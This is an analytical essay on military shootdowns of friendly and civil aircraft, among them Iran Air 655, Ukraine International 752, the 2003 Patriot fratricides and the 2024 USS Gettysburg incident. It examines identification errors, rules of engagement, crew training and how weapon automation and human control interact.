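Fogarty traced the error to a separate IFF console. The supervisor had selected the airliner's track over Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the range gate, the band of distance from which the console accepted replies, stayed over the airfield until someone moved it by hand. Atmospheric layers were carrying radio signals unusually far that morning, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered the query. Aegis never attached a Mode 2 reply to the airliner's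 track, but another operator typed "F-14" next to it on the large shared displays. Everyone could see that label there, but not that it was based on a single brief reading.

The role of the track number is less clear. The *Vincennes* first reported the Airbus over the data link as 4474, while USS *Sides*, a frigate 18 miles away, reported it as 4131. The software correctly identified the two tracks as one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. Three minutes later a British warship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the *Vincennes* who then looked up 4474 would have received that jet's speed and height. The tapes show that one operator selected 4474 for five seconds, when its recorded speed was 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 knots, although it never exceeded 385 before the missiles hit.

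This may be a coincidence. Fogarty ruled out a crossover because no second aircraft ever carried the number 4131, but someone could still have made a query under the old number. The tapes don't show whether this happened, because they did not record what the captain and his two senior advisers selected on their consoles.

### Warnings that the pilots probably did not hear

The Americans called the aircraft five times on 243.0 megahertz, the military distress frequency, and four times on 121.5, the civil one, with the last civil call coming from the *Sides*. The task force had briefed its ships to use 121.5 for airliners, so only those four calls had much chance of reaching the pilots. On 121.5, the *Vincennes* addressed an "unidentified" or "unknown" aircraft and gave its course, speed and altitude. Some of the calls on the military frequency were addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian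 F-14".

Fogarty concluded that such wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant. He also thought the pilots were probably not monitoring 121.5 while busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centres. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, held its own inquiry. According to *Excerpts From Report of ICAO Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989), the flight crew were properly qualified, and nothing indicated that they were physically or psychologically unfit.

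The crew of the *Vincennes* could not quickly ask air traffic control about the flight, because American ships in the Gulf had only one radio for civil frequencies. It was tuned to 121.5 MHz, and retuning it could take an hour. Obeying a ship's warning could also endanger an airliner. On 8 June, a British Airways crew had turned as another American ship directed and nearly collided with a second airliner.

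### The descent

Altitude was one of the few things that could have shown that the airliner was not a threat. Fogarty called it one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft has no hostile intent. When the Airbus was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began to report over the internal voice circuit that it was descending and speeding up. The tapes show that it climbed continuously from take-off until the missile hit, and his own console would have shown him the climb.

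Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who attributed the error to "scenario fulfilment", in which a person convinced of a story interprets new information to fit it. The coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking, and he feared that the gunboats were distracting his superiors. He reminded them of the aircraft whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was shouting.

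This diagnosis is plausible, but the specialists made it after the hearings had closed, and Fogarty offered a more ordinary explanation. The coordinator may have called out the range, which really was falling, and his listeners took it for altitude, or he may have confused the two figures himself. A clearer display would help if the figures were confused, but it might help less if the cause was a fixed expectation, because the coordinator already had the right number in front of him.

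Some of the low altitudes also came from crew members' memories. One recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet and 6 miles. The aircraft did pass through 7,800 feet as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

The false report reached Rogers because the officer beside him, his main adviser on air threats, passed it on without looking at his own console. The adviser later testified that he had no reason to doubt operators he knew to be reliable. The large displays could not show altitude, and Rogers relied on what people told him. Rogers had also reorganised the team for the Gulf. He had put his best air defence officer beside him, where that officer also handled the radio link to the task force commander, and had given an inexperienced officer the console from which air defence was normally coordinated. In the last minute, the inexperienced officer pressed "engage" four times without having selected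 a weapon.

### How the captain inferred hostile intent

The ROE required positive identification before an attack unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Rogers relied on this exception and later listed what had persuaded him.

Some items on the list were true. The aircraft had come from an airfield with fighters, was heading for his ship and had not answered warnings. The reports of a Mode 2 reply and a descent were false. Other items could hardly have counted in the airliner's favour, whatever the ship found. It detected no fighter radar, but an F-14 can attack with its radar off. The aircraft was inside a civil air corridor 20 miles wide, but it was about 3 miles from the centreline that airliners usually followed, and an attacker might use a corridor as cover.

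Rogers hesitated, letting the aircraft pass the 20-mile point because he had no electronic evidence of a fighter. When one officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. But he had learned of the aircraft less than four minutes before he fired, and during most of that time he was fighting the boats.

The crew's recent experience also suggested that an unidentified aircraft was more likely to be military than civil. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only 2 to airliners. But airlines had scheduled ten civil flights from Bandar Abbas on 3 July, while F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from there over the previous eight days. F-4 fighters also used the airfield, but an aircraft taking off that morning was far more likely to be an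 airliner than an F-14.

### The official verdict and its critics

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had and applied the ROE correctly, and that no American had been negligent or culpable. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

The senior officers who endorsed the report disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought neither that report nor the F-14 label was decisive. He argued that without the label the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He also argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles could still attack. He held Iran principally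 responsible because its boats had started the fight and its controllers had let an airliner fly into it.

Crowe's argument defends the captain but implies that the rules were flawed. If an airliner climbing in a civil corridor and sending a steady Mode 3 code was still a proper target, the rules left airliners almost no way to show that they were harmless. Fogarty nevertheless recommended no change to the ROE, but Crist ordered a correction to the directive that made every track from Iran an assumed enemy.

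Critics also point to the frigate *Sides*. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* stresses that her crew judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the launch. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Airbus was flying towards the *Vincennes*, while it was going to pass the *Sides*. But two of the frigate's crew had also recognised it as a routine Iranian passenger flight, so identification was possible with the equipment of the day. They said they told the officer in charge, who did not remember hearing it.

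Another objection concerns where the ships and the aircraft were. On the day of the shootdown, President Reagan called it "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). Fogarty found that the *Vincennes* entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight, which the ROE allowed in pursuit of boats that still posed a threat. Iran argued at the International Court of Justice that the airliner was in Iranian airspace when the missiles hit it. A captain in that position may still defend his ship, but it is harder to blame the airliner for flying towards the fighting.

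Nobody lost a command over the errors in the combat centre. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, the inquiry faulted Commander Lustig for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. In his covering memorandum, included in another copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report, the defence secretary ordered an administrative censure withdrawn. Fogarty asked for a study of stress among combat centre crews, and a US research programme on decision-making followed.

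### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's accident investigators issued their final report in March 2021. Canada, which lost 55 citizens, responded three months later with its own report, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021).

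Neither the Iranian nor the Canadian investigation of Flight 752 was complete. Iran had the launcher, the crew and the recordings, but its investigators treated the military's conduct as outside their scope. The Canadian team had classified intelligence and expert advice, but no access to the Iranian evidence. Canada was also seeking reparations from Iran.

At about 02:00 Tehran time, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. It expected a counterstrike and put its air defences on their highest alert. A Tor-M1, a vehicle with its own radars and short-range missiles, had been near Tehran's international airport since around midnight. According to Iran, the crew moved it 100 metres at 04:54 and then failed to align it properly with north, so every bearing on the operator's screen was wrong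 by 105 degrees. Binnie (2020) noted that Iran's first report had given the error as 107 degrees.

With such an error, an aircraft at a bearing of 135 degrees (southeast) would appear at about 240 degrees. The airport lay to the southeast, so an aircraft that had just taken off from Tehran appeared to the operator to be approaching from the direction of Iraq.

Flight 752 took off at 06:12. At 06:13:56 the operator detected it and took it for a cruise missile. Under the Guards' procedures, he had to contact a coordination centre, which would verify the target and decide whether he could fire. Iran's report states that he tried at 06:14:19 and that the message never reached the centre. He fired one missile 20 seconds later and a second 30 seconds after that. The burning aircraft turned back towards the airport and crashed at 06:18.

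OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran Military Shot Down Plane After Chain of Errors*, which quotes Iran's first report, confirms that firing without a reply after a failed call broke the approved procedure. Iran's investigators presented the loss as a chain of errors that could have been stopped at any point.

The misalignment explains only the false direction. The Government of Canada team's missile experts advised that the misalignment should not have affected how the operator perceived the target's speed or whether it was climbing, although they did not know how precisely this unit displayed altitude. The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian IFF equipment may use a different radio band from civil transponders, so the launcher may have been unable to read its signal.

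Expectation probably played a part here too. Air defence headquarters had warned units about incoming cruise missiles several times that night. The Canadian team's experts thought that the operator might have fixed on targets in his assigned sector and neglected signs that this one was an airliner. There is much less evidence for this than in the *Vincennes* case, because Iran has released neither the operator's testimony nor the launcher's recordings.

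### Where Iran and Canada disagree

The two governments agree that the operator mistook the airliner for a threat and fired without approval. The Canadian team found no sign that anyone had planned the shootdown. The governments disagree about how far up the chain of command the fault goes.

Iran states that the launcher was on standby from 04:54 until 06:07. If so, the misaligned radar was in use for only about seven minutes before the operator detected the airliner, and earlier departures would not have revealed the error. The Government of Canada team thought the unit was probably operating all along, since standby makes little sense on the highest alert. In that case, the four other airliners that left the airport after the reported move would have appeared in the wrong place. The launcher's commanders, who should have had accurate positions for civil flights, would have had several chances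 to notice.

The Canadian team's reasoning is sensible, but it is an inference from how a force on alert ought to behave, and the team's experts conceded that a radar on standby would have made the error harder to spot. Iran's account is also incomplete, because a launcher of this kind does not normally need realignment after moving 100 metres under its own power, and Iran has not explained why this one did.

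Iran's report treats the failed call as established fact, but the Canadian team could not confirm that the operator ever made it. If he did, the team thought an overloaded network was the most likely reason it failed, and it found no evidence of jamming. An overload should also have affected other launchers, but Iran has not reported that it did. According to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*, the Iranian investigators thought the second missile probably did not affect the aircraft. The Canadian team could not determine what damage it did.

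### The open airspace

Iran could have removed the danger to flight 752 by stopping departures from Tehran. Its military had assessed the risk of mistaking an airliner for an enemy as "very high" on routes across the Iraqi border and "high" on four airways in the west, but "low" for aircraft leaving Tehran. Controllers cleared the western airways at about 05:15. Departures continued, and nine flights left that morning before flight 752. Iran published its formal notices to pilots about the western restrictions only after the crash.

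From about 04:00, as a safeguard, controllers in Tehran needed military approval before an airliner could start its engines. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *Factual Report* (2020) records that controllers forwarded flight 752's request to an air defence coordination centre, which approved it. So about 20 minutes before the missile launch, someone in the air defence network knew that this aircraft was about to leave. Iran has not shown whether that information reached the launcher crew, and the approval could protect the aircraft only if they knew about it.

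Iran defended the decision by citing its long experience of managing civil traffic during the war with Iraq, and its report suggested that the airline should have followed events on social media. The Government of Canada team replied that only Iran's military knew where the launchers were and how ready they were to fire. No other airline with departures that morning had restricted its flights either. The American aviation regulator had barred US carriers from Iranian airspace at 03:40, citing possible misidentification, but the notice did not go to the Ukrainian airline.

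Similar charges had followed the 1988 shootdown. Fogarty held that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly close to a gunfight, and Crowe complained that few airlines had rerouted despite American warnings. But air corridors covered at least half of the Gulf, and more than 1,700 civil flights a week passed through one control centre alone. The American ships could not close those routes. In 2020 Iran controlled both the launcher and the airspace, so it could have kept airliners away from the launcher.

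### Would a stricter rule or a different display have stopped the launch?

A rule requiring positive identification in every case would have saved the airliner, because nobody on the *Vincennes* could have met it in time, but it would also have stopped Rogers from firing at a real F-14 on the same course. A narrower rule could have required the officer recommending an attack to read the target's altitude and IFF code from his own console. That check takes seconds, so it would have hindered the ship's defence much less. Crowe himself proposed that a senior officer confirm important reports as the captain neared the point of firing.

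A better display might also have helped. Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF gate follow the selected track automatically. The first change would have shown Rogers that the aircraft was climbing while he was hearing that it was descending. The second would probably have prevented the F-14 report. The altitude display alone might have prevented the shootdown if Crist was right about the importance of the reported descent. But if Crowe was right, Rogers would have fired anyway, and only a change in how the rules treated unknown aircraft would have prevented it.

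The Tor-M1 operator already had a strict rule and broke it. A clearer screen would not have helped either, because the direction was wrong before it reached the screen. He needed to compare his picture with a source outside the launcher. Overlaying the civil radar picture on his own would have shown an airliner to the southeast with no matching target on his screen, and a target to the southwest that was absent from civil radar. That comparison needs a working data link, which he may not have had. But before going on alert, the crew could have checked the launcher's alignment against any object whose true position they knew.

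A lock that blocked launch without a code from the coordination centre would have enforced the rule and prevented the shootdown of flight 752. It would also have stopped the crew from firing at a real cruise missile whenever the network failed, so a force that expects an attack on its communications has a reason not to install one.

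## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system with a radar, a control van and several launchers, all carried on trucks. During the American-led invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets and targeted a third. The software itself produced the wrong label, whereas on the *Vincennes* fifteen years earlier, the crew got the airliner's altitude wrong even though the computers had it right.

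| Local time | Aircraft | What the Patriot system reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March, 02:48 | British Tornado, Kuwait | An anti-radiation missile | Both crew members died |
| 24 March | US Air Force F-16, south of Najaf | An enemy, of a kind not made public | The F-16 fired first and damaged the radar; nobody was hurt |
| 3 April, 00:45 | US Navy F/A-18C, near Karbala | A ballistic missile | The pilot died |

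Published dates differ for all three incidents, partly because of time zones. It was still 22 March in London when the Tornado was shot down, and still 2 April in Washington when the F/A-18 was. The local time for the F/A-18 comes from a user-contributed record, Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*. FlightGlobal (2004) dates the F-16 incident to 25 March, but that was the day US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, announced it. According to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, the announcement placed the incident on Monday, 24 March.

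### A descending jet that matched a missile's profile

Patriot's task in the invasion was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general air defence role, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which aircraft launch to home in on a radar and destroy it.

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired. The Tornado had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet when the Patriot missile hit.

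The software had compared the track with stored criteria. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, it analysed speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, among other things. It also took the lack of an IFF reply into account. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which fly in many different ways. A fast jet descending towards an airfield, with a Patriot radar in front of it, met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met the criteria.

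A classification error is unusually hard to catch later. Identification is normally a separate step after classification, but a missile diving at a battery's radar is hostile regardless of its origin, so once the missile symbol appeared, the crew had little left to identify. Only a reply to the IFF query could still have saved the aircraft, and the system treated the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile.

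The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about. Ground staff had tested the encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. It thought a power failure was the most likely cause, because some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. Crews had procedures for returning without IFF, but they could use them only if they knew it had failed.

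The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although the Tornado could not have replied in Mode 1 either if its whole transponder had lost power.

Some early reports blamed the British crew. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* repeated a claim that the Tornado had missed the zone cleared for returning aircraft. The board found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures. Those procedures had been written without regard to the positions of the Patriot batteries.

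The battery also had little outside information, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a wider picture of the airspace.

Central Command found no negligence and disciplined no one. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command concluded the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied, but it listed the rules themselves among the causes. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

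### The F-16 that fired first

About a day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot responded by firing an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon the other battery's crew had thought they were facing. According to Government Executive, the Patriot crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover, and the system had misidentified the aircraft as an enemy.

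According to the Air Force, the pilot also made an identification error by mistaking an American radar for an Iraqi one. An article on the website Trench Art, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, quotes another F-16 pilot who was not sorry that there was one fewer Patriot radar. Patriots had regularly been locking on to American jets, and crews had made violent turns and frantic calls to radar planes to get them to stop. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew F/A-18s from the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*, named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns in his last e-mail home.

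### Two operating modes

Patriot can engage a target in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps track and label targets, but the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s and led a study of the two shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he writes that an engineer at the manufacturer told him the automatic mode's firing logic was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Safeguard's operators gave the system permission to fire, and it did most of the rest. That suited a nuclear war, when almost any risk of error was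 acceptable and few friendly aircraft would be so high up. Patriot covers lower, more crowded airspace, but its automatic mode still gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement.

When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised against using the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles came in too fast for the semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic. Hawley recalls stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army left the war with great confidence in the automatic mode. Hawley wrote a paper warning about this in 1992, but it had little effect.

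The Patriot's operating mode does not fully explain the loss of the Tornado. According to the British account, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and then launched the missile themselves. The software's classification still determined the result, even though a person apparently controlled the launch.

### An order to get ready

After the Tornado was lost, commanders told batteries to put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders wanted crews to take a second look at each target before firing.

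On the night of White's death, a Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was aimed at the battery and the troops it was defending. Central Command's summary found that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were watching the same hostile missile (quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, 2004).

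Accounts differ on whether the command centre ordered the battery to fire. The Washington Post reported that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the officer in charge there said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know that this would happen or forgot it under pressure. Another part of the official summary fits Hawley's version better. According to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of a news report from the time, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", and someone violated the procedures for obtaining that status.

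The official summary did not explain how anyone could confuse a jet with a much faster ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the software had not classified the jet at all. Electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that destroys its target by hitting it and switches on its own seeker as it gets close. When the seeker searched for a ballistic missile, it detected White's F/A-18.

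Other evidence supports this explanation without proving it. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* describes an Army command's finding that signals from the large amount of electronic equipment interfered with each other and might have contributed to the shootdown. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the MIT physicist Theodore Postol suggested that Patriot radars had picked up signals from neighbouring batteries. If so, the second battery's report was much weaker confirmation than it seemed, because the same interference could have caused errors at both batteries.

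An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the command centre because, it said, he had enough evidence to abort the missiles after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight. White had radioed that he saw the launches, and according to his father, the missiles reached him in less than ten seconds. Central Command decided against any disciplinary action.

### Success against missiles, failure with aircraft

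The Pentagon asked its advisory Defense Science Board to examine Patriot's whole record in the war. The Board kept its full report secret but published a summary (Defense Science Board, 2005), which judged the missile defence "a substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, and the Board considered the ninth probable. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

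Such figures had to be treated with care. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush claimed that Patriot had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds, but a congressional investigation later found at most four out of 47. The 2003 evidence is better because it does not depend on Patriot's own data alone. The Board also noted that the Iraqi missiles fired in 2003 were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had.

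The nine-out-of-nine figure also leaves out the missiles that Patriots never engaged. Iraq fired at least 23 missiles, according to the Army history that the Arms Control Association describes. Of the 14 not engaged, four were out of range, one blew up soon after launch, and the Army gave no official reason for the other nine, though at least three seem to have been heading somewhere harmless. Patriots shot down none of Iraq's cruise missiles, which fly low under power and can look like aircraft on radar. Some missiles got through during the same period in which the software was classifying jets as missiles.

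The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents:

- **IFF:** Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- **Shared information:** Patriot, radar planes and Aegis ships did not reliably exchange and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- **Operation:** the procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not this war.

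Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of fighting, and there were nine engagements of ballistic missiles. The Board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With about 60 batteries operating, Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen somewhere. The two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, but US Patriots engaged only 11 targets in the whole war, including the two friendly jets.

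Broad criteria and quick firing make sense when there are many enemy missiles and very few friendly aircraft, because a missed missile can kill many people, while a false alarm usually just wastes an interceptor. In Iraq, nearly every flying object was friendly, so the same settings produced few extra interceptions and put thousands of flights at risk. Someone could have changed the settings, but few people in the units understood them. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a paper from the U.S. Army's air defence school, found that general knowledge of the system's preset data and how they shaped the air battle was "minimal". It also found that Patriot sites in different countries had not told each other about anomalies they had seen.

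The Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control over major actions. Hawley (2007) quotes two unclassified passages from the Board's full report in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, which covers the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users. In one, the Board called for "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy". In the other, it said crews should train on confusing scenarios with surprises they had not been briefed on.

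### How free the crews were to disagree

Operators could veto a launch in automatic mode and refuse one in semi-automatic mode, but Hawley argues in two studies that they were poorly placed to do either.

Operational tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix this, and neither training nor standard procedures covered it. Hawley reports that crews instead learned from the prevailing culture to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". They trained largely on drills with a known correct response. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" a system for crews with so little training.

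Crews were also out of practice at tracking aircraft. The Army acknowledged in a briefing obtained by Government Executive that control officers had spent 12 years training mainly on ballistic missiles, and that some of their skills for tracking everything else had "atrophied". The Army had reduced its crews' training and experience after 1991.

Even well-trained operators find the job difficult, because they must watch a system that is nearly always right and notice within seconds when it is wrong. The general who asked for Hawley's study described this as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its formal controls, because the crew lacks the knowledge to overrule it. The problem goes beyond automation bias, because even a suspicious operator on the night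 of 23 March would have had little more than an IFF query and a radio to check the symbol against.

Hawley has a stake in this argument because he predicted the problem in 1992. But the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry also criticised the crews' training, so the argument does not depend on him.

### Whether there was time for a person to decide

Supporters of automation point out that a person cannot carefully identify a target that will arrive in seconds. The argument is strong for ballistic missiles. A battery had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage Iraq's short-range FROG-7 rockets. Hawley agrees that such engagements need more automation than the semi-automatic mode offers, and that a large salvo would overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds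 of lives and that he did not want the accidents to slow future operations.

The Tornado is a weaker example for this argument. Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence puts the decision at about one minute, Hawley's 2007 report puts it at less than ten seconds, and The Cove counts three minutes from classification to impact. These figures may measure different intervals. The Ministry's figure deserves the most weight for the decision, because the board had the Americans' witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. The board also found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, since the aircraft's flight path was about to change.

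Waiting for a better classification would still have been risky, because the crew would have died if the symbol had been right. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for such systems, defends the crew by arguing that the track was descending much more steeply than a normal landing and appeared to be seconds from impact. It is hard to blame them for firing, but their commanders could have made that choice less likely to arise by setting tighter criteria, supplying the missing Mode 1 codes, routing aircraft away from the batteries and providing a working data link. All of this had to be done before the aircraft appeared, and none of it would have delayed the crew's response afterwards.

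There was also a middle option between full automation and investigating every track by hand. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more say over firing without much delay. That seems right for nine missiles in a month, but it would be less convincing against dozens at once.

### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, first responded by withdrawing their authority to fire even in self-defence. Every launch now needed its specific approval. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction was never tested. Similar limits still applied when Hawley wrote in 2017.

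Another article by Hawley, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), describes Weapon Safe, a control the Army added later. With it on, the system cannot engage a track until an operator explicitly consents. This fixes the problem with the standby order, because bringing launchers to ready no longer fires them. It would have given the officer in the command centre another chance to stop, though he might well have consented, since everyone around him believed the track was a missile. It would not have saved the Tornado if, as the British account suggests, the Patriot crew chose to fire.

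Other changes affected the information crews receive. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists satellite radio links between battalions and higher headquarters, and software that better identifies, classifies and matches tracks. The Army also tried moving firing decisions from two people in a battery's van to a larger team at battalion level, modelled on the combat centre of an Aegis cruiser. The crew of the *Vincennes* had made its mistakes in such a centre, so a larger team with more screens did not guarantee correct decisions. The RAF planned to refit all its Tornados of this type with a newer IFF by mid-2007. Its commander also recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a live check with a controller after each take-off.

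Evidence on whether the American changes worked comes mainly from tests. In a 2006 trial of software written to correct the wartime faults, Hawley's team found that simulated fratricides, and the lost or mismatched tracks that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley partly blamed the crews' poor preparation, which also makes it harder to judge the software. After a later test, the Pentagon's testing director, Michael Gilmore, wrote that operating Patriot required more expertise than Army training provided.

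By 2017 trainees were learning to question the system's classifications and practising on incidents like those of 2003, but their courses were not substantially longer. The Army still moved people to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Hawley reported that the same kinds of error still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. Trench Art also mentions unconfirmed reports that a Ukrainian Patriot shot down one of Ukraine's own F-16s in August 2024.

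## Friendly jets shot down: USS Gettysburg in 2024, Kuwait and Hormuz in 2026

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired a missile at each of two F/A-18 fighters that were returning to the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second missed the other jet by about 100 feet. The cruiser's crew thought they were shooting at anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen.

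The *Gettysburg* belongs to the same class as the *Vincennes* and has a later version of the Aegis combat system. It was in charge of air and missile defence for the strike group, which consisted of the carrier and its escorts. The Navy published its investigation almost a year later, on 4 December 2025, as a heavily redacted 152-page report. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for insisting on being heard when a superior is making a mistake. The summary did not mention equipment, but the investigators also found that the systems that should have marked the jets as friendly had been failing for days and that the people on watch did not know it.

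### The night of 21 December

The strike group had entered the Red Sea a week earlier, and that evening it launched its first strikes on Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the *Gettysburg*'s crew expected, so commanders assigned some of the strike jets and tankers to help with the defence. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from the redacted report. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, gives the wrong date for the report's release but quotes the report at length. The time the data link came back is from Marine Corps Times.

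| GMT | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16:49 | Fighters take off to defend the group |
| 17:11 | An E-2D radar plane takes off |
| 18:15 | The *Gettysburg* reports losing Link 16, the data link for sharing tracks |
| 18:17 | The strike aircraft take off |
| 18:21 | The radar plane reports three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away |
| 20:03 | The strike aircraft report releasing their weapons; the radar plane tracks eight more threats |
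| Just after 21:00 | Link 16 returns |
| 21:51 | The last strike aircraft is back on the carrier |
| 23:23 | The *Gettysburg* detects two incoming tracks |
| 23:24 | The cruiser announces an engagement and fires its first missile |
| About 40 seconds later | The cruiser fires its second missile |

Marine Corps Times puts both launches about a minute later, between 23:25 and 23:26.

After 21:51 some defensive fighters, the tankers and the radar plane were still in the air, but observers on the *Gettysburg* believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. An F/A-18 that had been serving as a tanker was returning, followed by another F/A-18 it had just refuelled.

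While the two jets were returning, a new shift took over in the cruiser's combat information center, where the crew watches the sensors and controls the weapons. The crew reduced the main radar's coverage to avoid harming the ship's helicopter, which was coming in to land. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the radar plane's own radar malfunctioned, so the cruiser could not rely on it to make up for the lost coverage.

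Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, described the incident in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote in February 2025, before the Navy's report came out, and relied on unnamed sources. By his account, an operator received a valid IFF reply from the leading jet earlier that night. When full radar coverage returned after a break, the cruiser detected the jet again, and a different operator took it for an incoming missile. If Eyer is right, the break in coverage left the jet's track unconnected to the IFF reply, which was the best evidence of its identity.

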